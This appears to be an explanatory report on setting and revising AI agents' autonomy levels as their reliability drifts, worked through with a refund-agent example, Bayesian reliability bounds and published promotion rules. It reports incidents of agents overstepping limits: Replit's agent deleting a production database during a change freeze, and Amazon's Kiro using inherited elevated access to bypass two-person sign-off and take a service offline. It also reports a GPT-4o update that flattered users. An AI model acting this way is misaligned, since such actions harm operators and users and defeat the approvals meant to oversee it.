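# How fast to expand or withdraw the autonomy of AI agents whose reliability changes

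## The decision: autonomy, reliability and drift

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to take actions towards a goal that a person has set. It may issue refunds, change bookings or edit the code of a running website. An organisation that uses an agent has to decide which actions the agent may take alone and which a person must approve first. It also has to revisit that decision as evidence about the agent's errors comes in. This evidence arrives slowly because serious errors are rare, and the error rate may change in the meantime. The organisation therefore has to decide how fast to extend the agent's autonomy and how fast to withdraw it.

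### Autonomy levels

The field has no agreed definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's describes a language model that directs its own steps and tool use. The common core is enough for decisions about oversight, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a system that perceives inputs, reasons over them with some autonomy and acts towards goals its user has specified.

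An autonomy level is the set of actions an agent may take without a person approving each one first. Scales of such levels are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and places SAE J3016, the standard that grades driving automation, in the same lineage. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and a consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle or a consequential action needs a signature. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency stop. The user of a refund agent is an approver if the agent proposes each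 payment and waits for a signature, and an observer if it pays unattended.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability, so a highly capable agent may have to ask before every step and a weak one may run alone on a narrow job. They also propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have. A change of model, prompts, tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, because the evidence for it covers only one configuration. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) allows one AI system to have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. Similarly, a company might let its agent pay small refunds alone but require a person to approve large ones.

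A grant is a decision to raise an agent's autonomy level, and a revocation is a decision to lower it. To study what a higher level changes, Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into twelve kinds of failure. All twelve occurred at both low and high autonomy. The high-autonomy incidents, however, included harm to people who had never used the agent, irreversible actions, and cases in which people had stopped supervising a system that still seemed to work well. Incidents reach public repositories because they caused harm or controversy, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

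### Reliability and capability

An agent's capability is what it can do, and its reliability is how far one can count on it to do so. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that this definition requires a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and bounded operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents have none of these yet. A refund desk comes much closer to having them, so a narrow measure is enough here. Reliability will mean one minus the probability of a harmful error on a task of a stated kind under stated conditions, where a harmful error is an action that would cause real loss if nobody stopped it.

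Rabanser and colleagues use a wider notion of reliability for agents in general. They reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and similar industries, found four recurring concerns, and turned them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; use of resources | Repeated runs of one task end alike, follow similar paths and cost about the same |
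| Robustness | Tool faults; changes in the environment; rewording of the request | Accuracy holds when a tool fails, a data format changes or a customer uses other words |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two | Stated confidence matches the success rate and is higher on the tasks the agent gets right |
| Safety | Compliance; severity of harm | The agent seldom breaks a rule, and does little damage when it does |

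Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much autonomy to grant an agent, as the metric for outcome consistency shows. The metric gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed, and averages the scores across tasks. Two agents can both succeed 60% of the time and have very different scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same six tasks in ten and always fails on the other four scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04. An organisation could let the first agent work alone on the kinds of task it always gets right, but there are no such tasks for the second.

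Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds, and the researchers used only the 26 airline tasks left after a check for faulty answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times, and in further runs the researchers reworded the instructions, altered data formats or made tools fail. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

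That overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. The newest models did markedly better on safety than their predecessors, so the result is not evidence that harmful errors are as common as they were in 2024. It does show that a jump in benchmark accuracy is weak grounds for granting more autonomy. Wrong charges and refunds, which are directly relevant to a refund agent, were the most common violation on τ-bench. The 26 tasks were attempted five times each, and an agent that commits one harmful error per 1,000 tasks has an 88% chance of committing none in those 130 attempts.

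### Why reliability drifts

Drift is a change in reliability over time, sudden or gradual, for better or worse. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, distinguishes two forms. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a holiday season brings a refund desk more disputed claims. In concept drift, the right response to the same input changes, as when the company shortens its return window and a refund that was correct under the old policy becomes an error. Alenezi adds that the provider may replace the underlying model, so an agent never reaches a final state.

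A replacement of that kind went wrong in April 2025, though in a chatbot rather than an agent. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the likely cause was a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that together weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The update had done well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy. The fault was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours.

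Reliability can also fall while the model stays the same, because of problems in the hardware and software that run it. In autumn 2025 users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had become worse, although the company's main product metrics showed no decline. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes the search for a cause, which found smaller problems rather than a single large fault. Engineers tested each type of hardware separately, found slightly weaker performance on some older machines and removed them. They also found a bug in the software that constrains the model's output. The bug made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

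Three changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, perform worse in March and April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort to reduce waiting times, and it restored the old setting on 7 April. A caching bug began on 26 March and lasted until 10 April. An instruction to be less wordy, added on 16 April, reduced the quality of the code and was removed four days later. Each change affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague and patchy decline. Anthropic reported that it could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and that its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. InfoQ (2026) gives three reasons: staff were using different builds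 from the public, the bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

Some drift builds up inside a single session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation nearly fills that space, Codex summarises it, clears the space and continues from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance falls as these summaries accumulate, and the company advised starting a new conversation. The Claude Code bug of 26 March affected sessions that had been idle for an hour. The software should then have cleared the model's earlier reasoning once, but it kept clearing it at every turn, which left the agent "forgetful and repetitive", according to Anthropic's account (quoted in Willison, 2026). An agent may thus be reliable in the first hour of a session and less so in the fifth, and a record that pools the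 two hours will not show its reliability in either.

A change in the mix of tasks is harder to document. In the closest case, the Codex investigation, OpenAI found that users had been connecting more external tools to the agent. It recommended simpler setups but traced no measured decline to the trend. There is still good reason to expect the effect. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the research by Rabanser's group, notes that an agent that does well on one type of task may struggle on another. Suppose an agent makes one harmful error per 10,000 simple refunds and one per 1,000 disputed refunds. If the disputed share grows from 5% to 30%, the unchanged agent's overall error rate rises from about 1 in 6,900 to about 1 in 2,700.

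Drift can also make an agent more reliable. A provider may fix a bug, or a new model may break fewer rules than the old one. The safety results of Rabanser and colleagues suggest that new models often do. An organisation that doesn't notice the improvement keeps paying for checks the agent no longer needs.

### The running example and the four mistakes

A company uses an agent to issue 1,000 refunds a day. The agent is in either a good state or a degraded one. A harmful error costs $3,000 if nobody stops it. A reviewer costs $1 a task and catches every error.

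| | Good state | Degraded state |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| Expected loss per task without review | $0.30 | $3.00 |
| Cost of review per task | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Autonomy compared with review, per task | gains $0.70 | loses $2.00 |
| Autonomy compared with review, per day | gains $700 | loses $2,000 |

Autonomy saves money when the error rate times $3,000 is less than $1, so the break-even error rate is 1 in 3,000. This is a demanding standard. *New Paper* (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan) suggests that high-stakes unattended work needs accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stops being a concern. The degraded agent here gets 99.9% of its refunds right and still loses the company $2,000 a day.

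The example leaves out several complications to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. In practice, error rates take more than two values, losses vary, and human reviewers miss errors. Feng and colleagues count "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver's role.

The company can go wrong in four ways. One is to grant autonomy too early, which happens if the agent is degraded when review stops. Each day then costs $2,000. The loss can be much larger when an action is hard to reverse, as in two incidents that Wang and colleagues recount. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes. The same year, Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen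 hours.

Granting autonomy too late wastes $700 a day on checking a good agent. Incident reports never record this loss, so it is easy to overlook. Revoking autonomy too early, because of a false alarm (an alarm when reliability has not changed), also costs $700 a day. Recalling the fallback, the people who take over the work, may cost more than the $1 a task in the table. Revoking too late costs $2,000 for each day of detection delay, the period between a change in reliability and the alarm. Claude Code ran on its lowered setting for 34 days, and a delay that long would cost $68,000.

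The company cannot observe the agent's state, so it has to rely on a belief b, the probability that the agent is now in the good state given the evidence so far. Autonomy on the next task is worth 0.70b − 2.00(1 − b) dollars more than review. This difference is zero at the break-even belief, b = 2.00/2.70, or about 74%. The break-even belief depends heavily on the price of review, falling to 37% at $2 a task and rising to 93% at 50 cents.

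Bayes' rule gives the way to revise a belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on the good state are b/(1 − b), so a belief of 74% corresponds to odds of about 2.9 to 1. The rule reads:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence in the good state ÷ probability of the evidence in the degraded state)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For a harmful error it is 1/10,000 divided by 1/1,000, or one tenth. For a task without one it is 0.9999 divided by 0.999, or about 1.0009. A single harmful error divides the odds by ten, while a task without one raises them by less than 0.1 per cent.

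Suppose the company starts with even odds and reviews everything. After a clean first day of 1,000 refunds, the odds are about 2.5 to 1 and the belief is 71%, just short of break-even. Another 166 clean refunds would raise it past that point. If the reviewer instead stops a harmful error on the next task, the belief drops to 20%. Offsetting that error takes about 2,560 clean refunds, or more than two and a half days of work. It takes longer if the agent's state may have changed in the meantime, because older refunds then count for less.

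## How much a good record proves

The calculation in which the company broke even after 1,166 clean refunds assumes that the agent makes harmful errors at one of two known rates. A company with a new agent doesn't know that much. Suppose for now that the error rate never changes but could have any value.

### The zero-failure bound

If the agent makes a harmful error with probability p on each task, independently of the others, it completes n tasks without one with probability (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a long clean run unlikely, so the company can reject every p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it cannot reject solves

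(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After n clean tasks, the 95% upper limit on the error rate p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tasks, the limit is about 1 in 100.

The company needs about 9,000 refunds without an error, or nine days of work, to show that the agent's error rate is below the break-even rate of 1 in 3,000. A degraded agent has about one chance in 8,000 of passing this test, but an agent in the good state, which makes one error per 10,000 tasks, has only a 41% chance. Even when a good agent passes, the nine days of review have cost the company $6,300 more than autonomy would have.

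A good agent is more likely to pass a longer test that allows an error or two. With one error allowed, the upper limit becomes about 4.7/n, so the test needs 14,200 refunds, and a good agent passes 58% of the time. With two allowed, the test needs 18,900 refunds, and a good agent passes 71% of the time. The company has to fix the test's length and the number of errors allowed in advance, because a test that may stop early needs a different calculation.

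*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that classical confidence, like the 95% here, describes the test. An agent with a rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this agent's rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, the company needs a belief about the agent from before the test.

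### Rates too low to test

Aviation engineers met this problem before AI agents existed. Rules for civil aircraft require catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is expected in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. Regulators translate this into a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini, and in a separate paper Butler and Finelli, argued that nobody could establish such a rate for software before it entered service, because testing would take too long and no one could convincingly show that the software was free of faults.

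*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes how regulators responded in different ways. Western aviation authorities don't ask for statistical proof about design faults and accept evidence that the developers followed good practice. Britain's nuclear regulator wants both that evidence and independent checks, including statistical tests. It can ask for statistical tests because each protection system in a nuclear power plant is one of several layers and has a less extreme reliability target.

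In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far, and the developer would need more miles if anyone died. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

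The difficulty of proving reliability from a record depends on how rare the failure is. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so fewer than two million miles without one would be enough to show that a driverless car matches them on crashes. Companies passed that distance long ago. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, reports the finding in its title but adds that the public crash databases make such comparisons hard.

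The time needed to test a refund agent depends as much on the volume of work as on the rarity of errors. A desk that handles 1,000 refunds a day can run the 9,000-task test in nine days, but one that handles 20 a day would need 15 months, and the agent is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

### Starting from the worst defensible belief

Operators who put an agent to work already have some reason to think it is good. Bayes' rule can combine that prior belief with the agent's record, but in its textbook form it requires a probability for every possible error rate. A common shortcut is the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n tasks without an error, the expected error rate is then 1/(n + 2), and autonomy breaks even after about 3,000 refunds. But this prior treats an agent fit for a trial as just as likely to get 95% of its refunds wrong as 5%,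 which no one believes. The choice of prior would hardly matter if many errors had been observed, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the conclusion depends heavily on it when there are none.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which goes back to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), doesn't require the assessor to invent a detailed prior distribution. The assessor states only the few beliefs that evidence can support, such as "I am 80% sure that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Infinitely many prior distributions fit such a statement, and the method reports the conclusion from whichever one is least favourable once the test results are taken into account.

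Zhao and colleagues proved what the worst distribution looks like. Let ε be the rate the developers aimed for, θ the prior probability that they achieved it, and p the highest acceptable rate. If the record is clean, the worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε, the highest rate the stated belief allows. It puts all the remaining doubt just above p, where an unacceptable agent is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. The odds that the agent is acceptable are then at least

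θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule again, but with pessimistic assumptions for the two rates instead of known values. A developer who is 90% sure that its driverless car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

The last three rows below come from applying the formula to the refund agent, with ε at 1 in 10,000 and p at 1 in 3,000. All figures are rounded.

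| Starting point | What the company requires | Clean refunds needed | Good agent passes | Degraded agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two known rates, even odds | Autonomy pays on average | 1,170 | 89% | 31% |
| Uniform prior | Autonomy pays on average | 3,000 | 74% | 5% |
| No prior belief | 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 | 41% | 0.01% |
| 90% sure of at most 1 in 10,000 | 95% probability of a rate below 1 in 3,000 | 3,200 | 73% | 4% |
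| 80% sure | The same | 6,700 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 50% sure | The same | 12,600 | 28% | Almost never |

The pace of the first grant of autonomy thus varies about tenfold, depending on what the company believes and requires beforehand. An average is a sensible criterion for losses of $3,000 that a company can absorb many times over, but much less so for a single ruinous loss. Prior belief speeds up the grant only when it is strong. Under the worst case, a company that is 50% sure needs more evidence than the classical test requires.

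Strong belief needs good grounds, such as simulations, verified safety checks or the later record of similar systems, and those grounds can fail. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which had passed a thorough and costly assessment. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) shows that a little doubt can largely determine the expected failure rate. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is 1 in 10 million, but thinks it might otherwise be 1 in 100. The expected rate is then about 1 in 1,000. Strigini's remedy is a backup claim, a separate argument that the rate is no worse than, say, 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim is wrong. That would lower the expected rate to about 1 in 100,000. For a refund agent, a fixed rule that blocks unusual payments could support such a claim.

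Writing to a safety engineers' mailing list in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher from the 2020 study concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove and depend heavily on prior confidence.

The record may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because errors often come in clusters. An agent that misreads a new policy may get every claim under that policy wrong. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each error is followed by another with some fixed probability. If that probability is 90%, errors arrive in runs of ten on average. An agent with an overall error rate of 1 in 3,000 then starts a run about once in 30,000 tasks, and it has a 74% chance of completing 9,000 refunds without an error, compared with 5% if its errors were independent. The company would need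 about ten times as many refunds to make the test as strong as it would be with independent errors.

A good record can also mislead if the logs are poor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log counts both kinds of failure together, even a cautious analysis can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For the same reason, it would help a refund desk to log wrongful payments and wrongful refusals separately.

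### How large the next stage may be

A company can expand an agent's autonomy in stages, using a clean record at each stage to justify work on a somewhat larger scale. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification in these terms. Test flights before certification may number about a thousand, while the Airbus A320 family had already made 62 million flights. The tests cannot justify confidence in all of those flights, but they can justify confidence in the first six months of a small fleet. If that fleet's record is clean, it supports confidence in the next six months of a larger one.

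With the uniform prior, the size of the next stage takes one line to derive. The chance of m more clean tasks after n clean ones is the average of (1 − p)^(n+m) over all values of p, divided by the average of (1 − p)^n:

(1/(n + m + 1)) ÷ (1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

If the company wants this chance to be at least 90%, m can be at most (n + 1)/9, so after nine clean days the next stage can last one day. For a 99% chance, the limit is about n/99.

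The risk also accumulates over the stages. If the company accepts a 10% risk of an error per stage, each stage enlarges the total record by a ninth, so it needs 22 stages to get from 9,000 clean refunds to 90,000. By the same formula, the chance of getting there without an error is 10%.

Growth can be much faster if the company has good reason to think the system may be practically perfect. Bishop and colleagues call their method "confidence bootstrapping". The assessor states only the prior probability that the system will never fail, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. The answer depends only on the ratio of the next stage to the past record.

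| Next stage, as a multiple of the clean record | Prior belief in perfection needed for 90% confidence | For 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% |

As an example of "the worst", an assessor might have a 90% belief that the agent is perfect when the next stage is five times as long as the record. The remaining 10% of belief lowers confidence most if it falls on an error rate low enough to have escaped notice so far but high enough to matter soon. At the worst such rate, the past record had a 69% chance of being clean, but the past and next stages together have only an 11% chance. Overall confidence in a clean next stage is then 94%. The same calculation reveals a hidden assumption in the uniform prior, which allows growth of one ninth per stage at 90% confidence. A worst-case assessor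 would need a 12% belief in perfection to justify the same growth.

In the bottom row, where the stage is a hundred times longer than the record, the resulting confidence is only slightly higher than the prior belief, so the record adds almost nothing.

Bishop and colleagues apply the method to test cars. A developer is 80% sure that accidents are extremely rare and wants 90% confidence in each stage, so each stage may be three times as large as the record so far. The developer runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 car-months without an accident justify another 39, which is 4.3 months of driving for a fleet of nine.

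The permission covers a fixed amount of work, so a growing operation uses it up faster. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day for nine clean days, and that this record supports five times as much work again, or 45,000 refunds. That is enough for 45 days at the same rate, but only four and a half days if the company opens the agent to ten times as many customers and it handles 10,000 refunds a day.

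The method has a serious limitation for the refund agent, because even an agent known to be in the good state can complete only about 1,050 tasks before its chance of having made no errors falls below 90%. A rule that demands 90% confidence in no errors could therefore never allow it more than a day of autonomy at a time, although it saves the company $700 on each of those days. Bishop and colleagues accept that a single mishap destroys all confidence under their method. They recommend it for systems that should never fail, such as a driverless train on a closed track, and for the early months of systems that will eventually fail. Among AI agents, it is better suited to those whose errors could be catastrophic, such as deleting a production database, than to those that issue refunds.

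Relying on a good record also requires that the system and its work stay the same. A driving record from summer is weak evidence of how a system will drive in winter. Reusing a record after a change requires extra assumptions, like those in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026).

### Published promotion rules for AI agents

Several organisations and engineers have published rules under which an AI agent earns more autonomy after a short record of success. Under the zero-failure bound, n successes in n attempts support a success rate above 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. Twelve successes in twelve attempts therefore support a rate above about 78%. An agent that fails one task in five has about a 7% chance of producing that record.

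*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes one such rule. Every agent starts on probation, with permission only to read and list data, and can rise through three further tiers. The top tier gives full access, with audits only after the fact. An agent's tier depends on a score from 0 to 100 that combines accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each) and efficiency (15%) over its last 50 actions. For promotion, the score must stay above a threshold for the whole window. This threshold is five points above the floor of the new tier, so an agent needs 96 points to enter a top tier that begins at 91. Demotion happens at the floor, and the five-point gap stops an agent near the boundary from moving back and forth. Demotion is immediate if the separate safety measure falls below its own minimum or the system detects an attempt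 to hijack the agent with hidden instructions.

Fifty actions without a harmful error support an upper limit of 1 in 17 on the rate of harmful errors. If the first score in the window covers 50 earlier actions, the record is 100 actions long and the limit is 1 in 34. The degraded refund agent has a 95% chance of completing 50 actions without a harmful error and a 90% chance of completing 100. So the score can rule out an agent that makes a harmful error in one of every ten actions, but it can hardly distinguish the two states in the running example.

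Besides using the score, AWS requires each new version of an agent to pass tests that include hostile requests, and one unauthorised action fails it. The system also inserts artificial cases with known answers into live traffic. If staff reject 30% of the agent's proposals, its safety measure cannot exceed 70. These checks can support a prior belief in the agent, but the published rule does not put a number on that belief or make the length of the window depend on it.

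Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, proposes a standard to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The document is an individual draft with no official standing. It scores an agent on five questions:

- whether its stated confidence matches the results
- whether it asks for help at the right moments
- whether it finishes its tasks
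- how often it has to undo its own actions
- whether it adapts after a refusal

The system may recommend more authority once every score is based on at least 20 sessions, every score meets the operator's threshold, no score is declining, and no strongly negative event has occurred in the past 30 days. A person must then approve the change.

If a session counts as one task, 20 clean sessions support an upper limit of about 1 in 7 on the failure rate. In Sato's example, an agent receives the highest level of authority after 30 sessions, 26 of which reached their goal. That record supports a success rate above about 72%. How much evidence the 30-day condition adds depends on traffic. Thirty clean days would support a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 1,000 refunds a day, but only 1 in 10 at one refund a day. A condition stated in tasks would require the same amount of evidence in both cases.

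Sato's demotion rule lets operators automate reductions of authority only when the system classes their urgency as advisory. Reductions classed as recommended or required always wait for a person, so the most urgent revocations may be the slowest.

*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) defines five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from only suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. Each level above the lowest has an evidence gate. For example, before agents can build on one another's work, independent checks must cover at least 95% of the tasks they report as complete. In the 45 working sessions studied, all from one developer, the figure was 42.2% (136 of 322). Demotion is automatic when repeated tests or live results push a measure past its threshold. The gates state no sample size, so 19 verified tasks out of 20 would meet the 95% target as well as 1,900 out of 2,000. Even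 a perfect record would need 59 tasks to support a rate above 95% with 95% confidence. "Verified" also means only that a check took place after the last edit, because the prototype does not yet record whether the check passed.

None of these records comes close to 9,000 tasks, but the rules can still be justified for cheap, reversible actions. If a review costs $1, an action whose failure would cost $3,000 needs a failure rate below 1 in 3,000 to go unreviewed, but an upper limit of 1 in 17 is enough when a failure would cost less than $17. Making errors easier to undo lowers the loss and so shortens the record required. AWS, for example, saves the state of the system before each action so that operators can restore it.

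The refund company could build its own ladder of refund limits on this principle. If a wrongful refund costs the company no more than the sum paid out, a limit of L dollars on unattended refunds requires about 3L clean tasks. Fifty clean tasks would justify a limit of about $17. Three hundred would justify $100 and take less than a third of a day. The full nine days would be needed only for a limit of $3,000.

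The reply fails once the agent's permissions extend beyond actions whose errors cost little. AWS lists refunds and account deletions among agents' actions, but its top tier makes no exception for costly or irreversible actions, so an operator who adopts the template would have to add one. The ladder also has a weakness, because a good record on small refunds doesn't show how well the agent will handle large ones. If large claims are more often disputed, the agent may make more errors on them, so the company should review a sample of large claims before it raises the limit.

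## What drift does to past evidence

The company needs nine days to collect 9,000 clean refunds, and the record supports its conclusion only if the agent has not changed in the meantime. If a good agent can degrade at any moment without anyone noticing, evidence loses value as it ages, and even an endless clean record leaves some doubt.

### A model with a hidden state

On each task, an agent in the good state becomes degraded with probability *a*, the drift rate. It then stays degraded until someone repairs or replaces it. The company sees the agent's errors but not its state, so this is a hidden Markov model. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, credit Shiryaev with the study of such changes, which are permanent and equally likely at every step until they happen.

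Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, put the lag between detecting drift and installing a corrected model at hours to weeks. They also model drift as random movement between states, but they assume that the operator can see the current state, whereas the refund company has to infer it.

Ford, James and Molloy (2019), in *On the Informativeness of Measurements in Shiryaev's Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*, give the exact rule for updating the belief b. It has two steps for each task:

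1. Allow for drift by lowering the belief from b to (1 − a)b.
2. Allow for the evidence by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is about e^0.0009 for a clean refund and 1/10 for a harmful error.

Without drift, as before, one error cancels the evidence from about 2,560 clean refunds. Both reliable and degraded agents complete nearly every task without an error, so a clean task hardly distinguishes them, but a degraded agent is ten times as likely to make an error. The company therefore gains trust in an agent slowly and loses it quickly, even before considering that a bad grant is worse than a needless review.

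The difference is smaller over a whole day because errors are rare. As a geometric average, 1,000 tasks roughly double the odds that the agent is good if it is good, and divide them by four if it is degraded.

An error can reduce trust far more when the company does not know the two error rates. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many clean decisions a driverless car's safety monitor needs after one failure to regain 95% confidence, under worst-case beliefs. If the evidence doesn't rule out that a good monitor almost never fails in one of the two possible ways, a single failure of that kind counts so heavily against the monitor that no number of clean decisions can restore that confidence.

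Some evidence suggests that language models have hidden states of this sort, though over a conversation rather than over months. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark tasks without clearing the conversation. They fitted three states to Claude's results on reasoning tasks, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. After each task, Claude had a 2% to 6% chance of leaving its current state. A model that treated the results as independent gave a narrower range for Claude's reliability, which the researchers take as a sign of overconfidence.

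The evidence is weak, however. The three-state model predicted later results only slightly better than a one-state model, and one state was enough for Claude's coding tasks and GPT-5.2's reasoning tasks. Shuffling the results should have destroyed any dependence between neighbouring tasks, yet the three-state model's range stayed about as wide. Much of the extra width may therefore come from the model's greater flexibility. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept.

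### The ceiling on belief

A clean refund raises the belief by about 0.0009 × b(1 − b), while drift lowers it by a × b. As b approaches 1, the gain shrinks towards zero but the loss does not. The belief stops rising where the two are equal:

highest belief = 1 − a/0.0009

If drift happens on average once every 60,000 tasks, which is about once every two months at 1,000 refunds a day, a clean record cannot raise the belief above about 98%. The table gives the ceiling for other drift rates, again with a break-even belief of 74%.

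| Drift happens on average once in | Highest belief | Clean refunds needed to go from even odds to break-even | Errors in quick succession that take the highest belief below break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365,000 tasks (a year) | 99.7% | 1,180 | 3 |
| 60,000 tasks (two months) | 98% | 1,230 | 2 |
| 30,000 tasks (a month) | 96% | 1,300 | 1 |
| 7,000 tasks (a week) | 84% | 2,130 | 1 |
| 2,000 tasks (two days) | 44% | Never enough | Already below |

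The ceiling falls below the break-even belief when drift happens more often than about once in 4,300 tasks. No clean record of this kind can then justify autonomy if the company judges it by its value on the next task.

Rare drift hardly delays the first grant of autonomy, but it greatly limits how much confidence a good record can build. Without drift, 30 clean days would raise the odds that the agent is reliable from even to about 540 billion to 1, and it would take twelve errors in quick succession to bring them below break-even. With drift once in two months, two errors are enough. A company that ignores drift will therefore keep trusting an agent with a long good record well after it has become unreliable.

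The drift rate is uncertain. Claude Code had three harmful changes between 4 March and 16 April 2026, or about one every three weeks. If that bad period were typical, the ceiling at 1,000 tasks a day would be about 95%.

The ceiling also assumes that the company learns of every harmful error immediately. If it stops reviewing and hears nothing about the results, only the drift step of the update remains. If drift happens once in two months, a belief of 98% then falls to break-even after about 17,000 tasks, or 17 days.

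When drift is frequent, the belief can mislead even a company that sees every error. Ford and colleagues compared the drift rate with the average evidence that one observation provides while nothing has changed. If the drift rate is higher, a belief that has fallen low enough is likely to keep falling even though the system is still good. For the refund agent, the average evidence is about 0.00067 per task, allowing for a good agent's occasional errors, so this can happen when drift occurs more often than once in 1,500 tasks.

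Ford and colleagues showed this effect in simulations of 5,000 readings each, in which nothing changed. When the readings were too uninformative, the rule came to assign a high probability to a change having occurred. A company in this position would learn little about its agent from harmful errors, because its belief about the agent would mostly reflect its assumption about drift.

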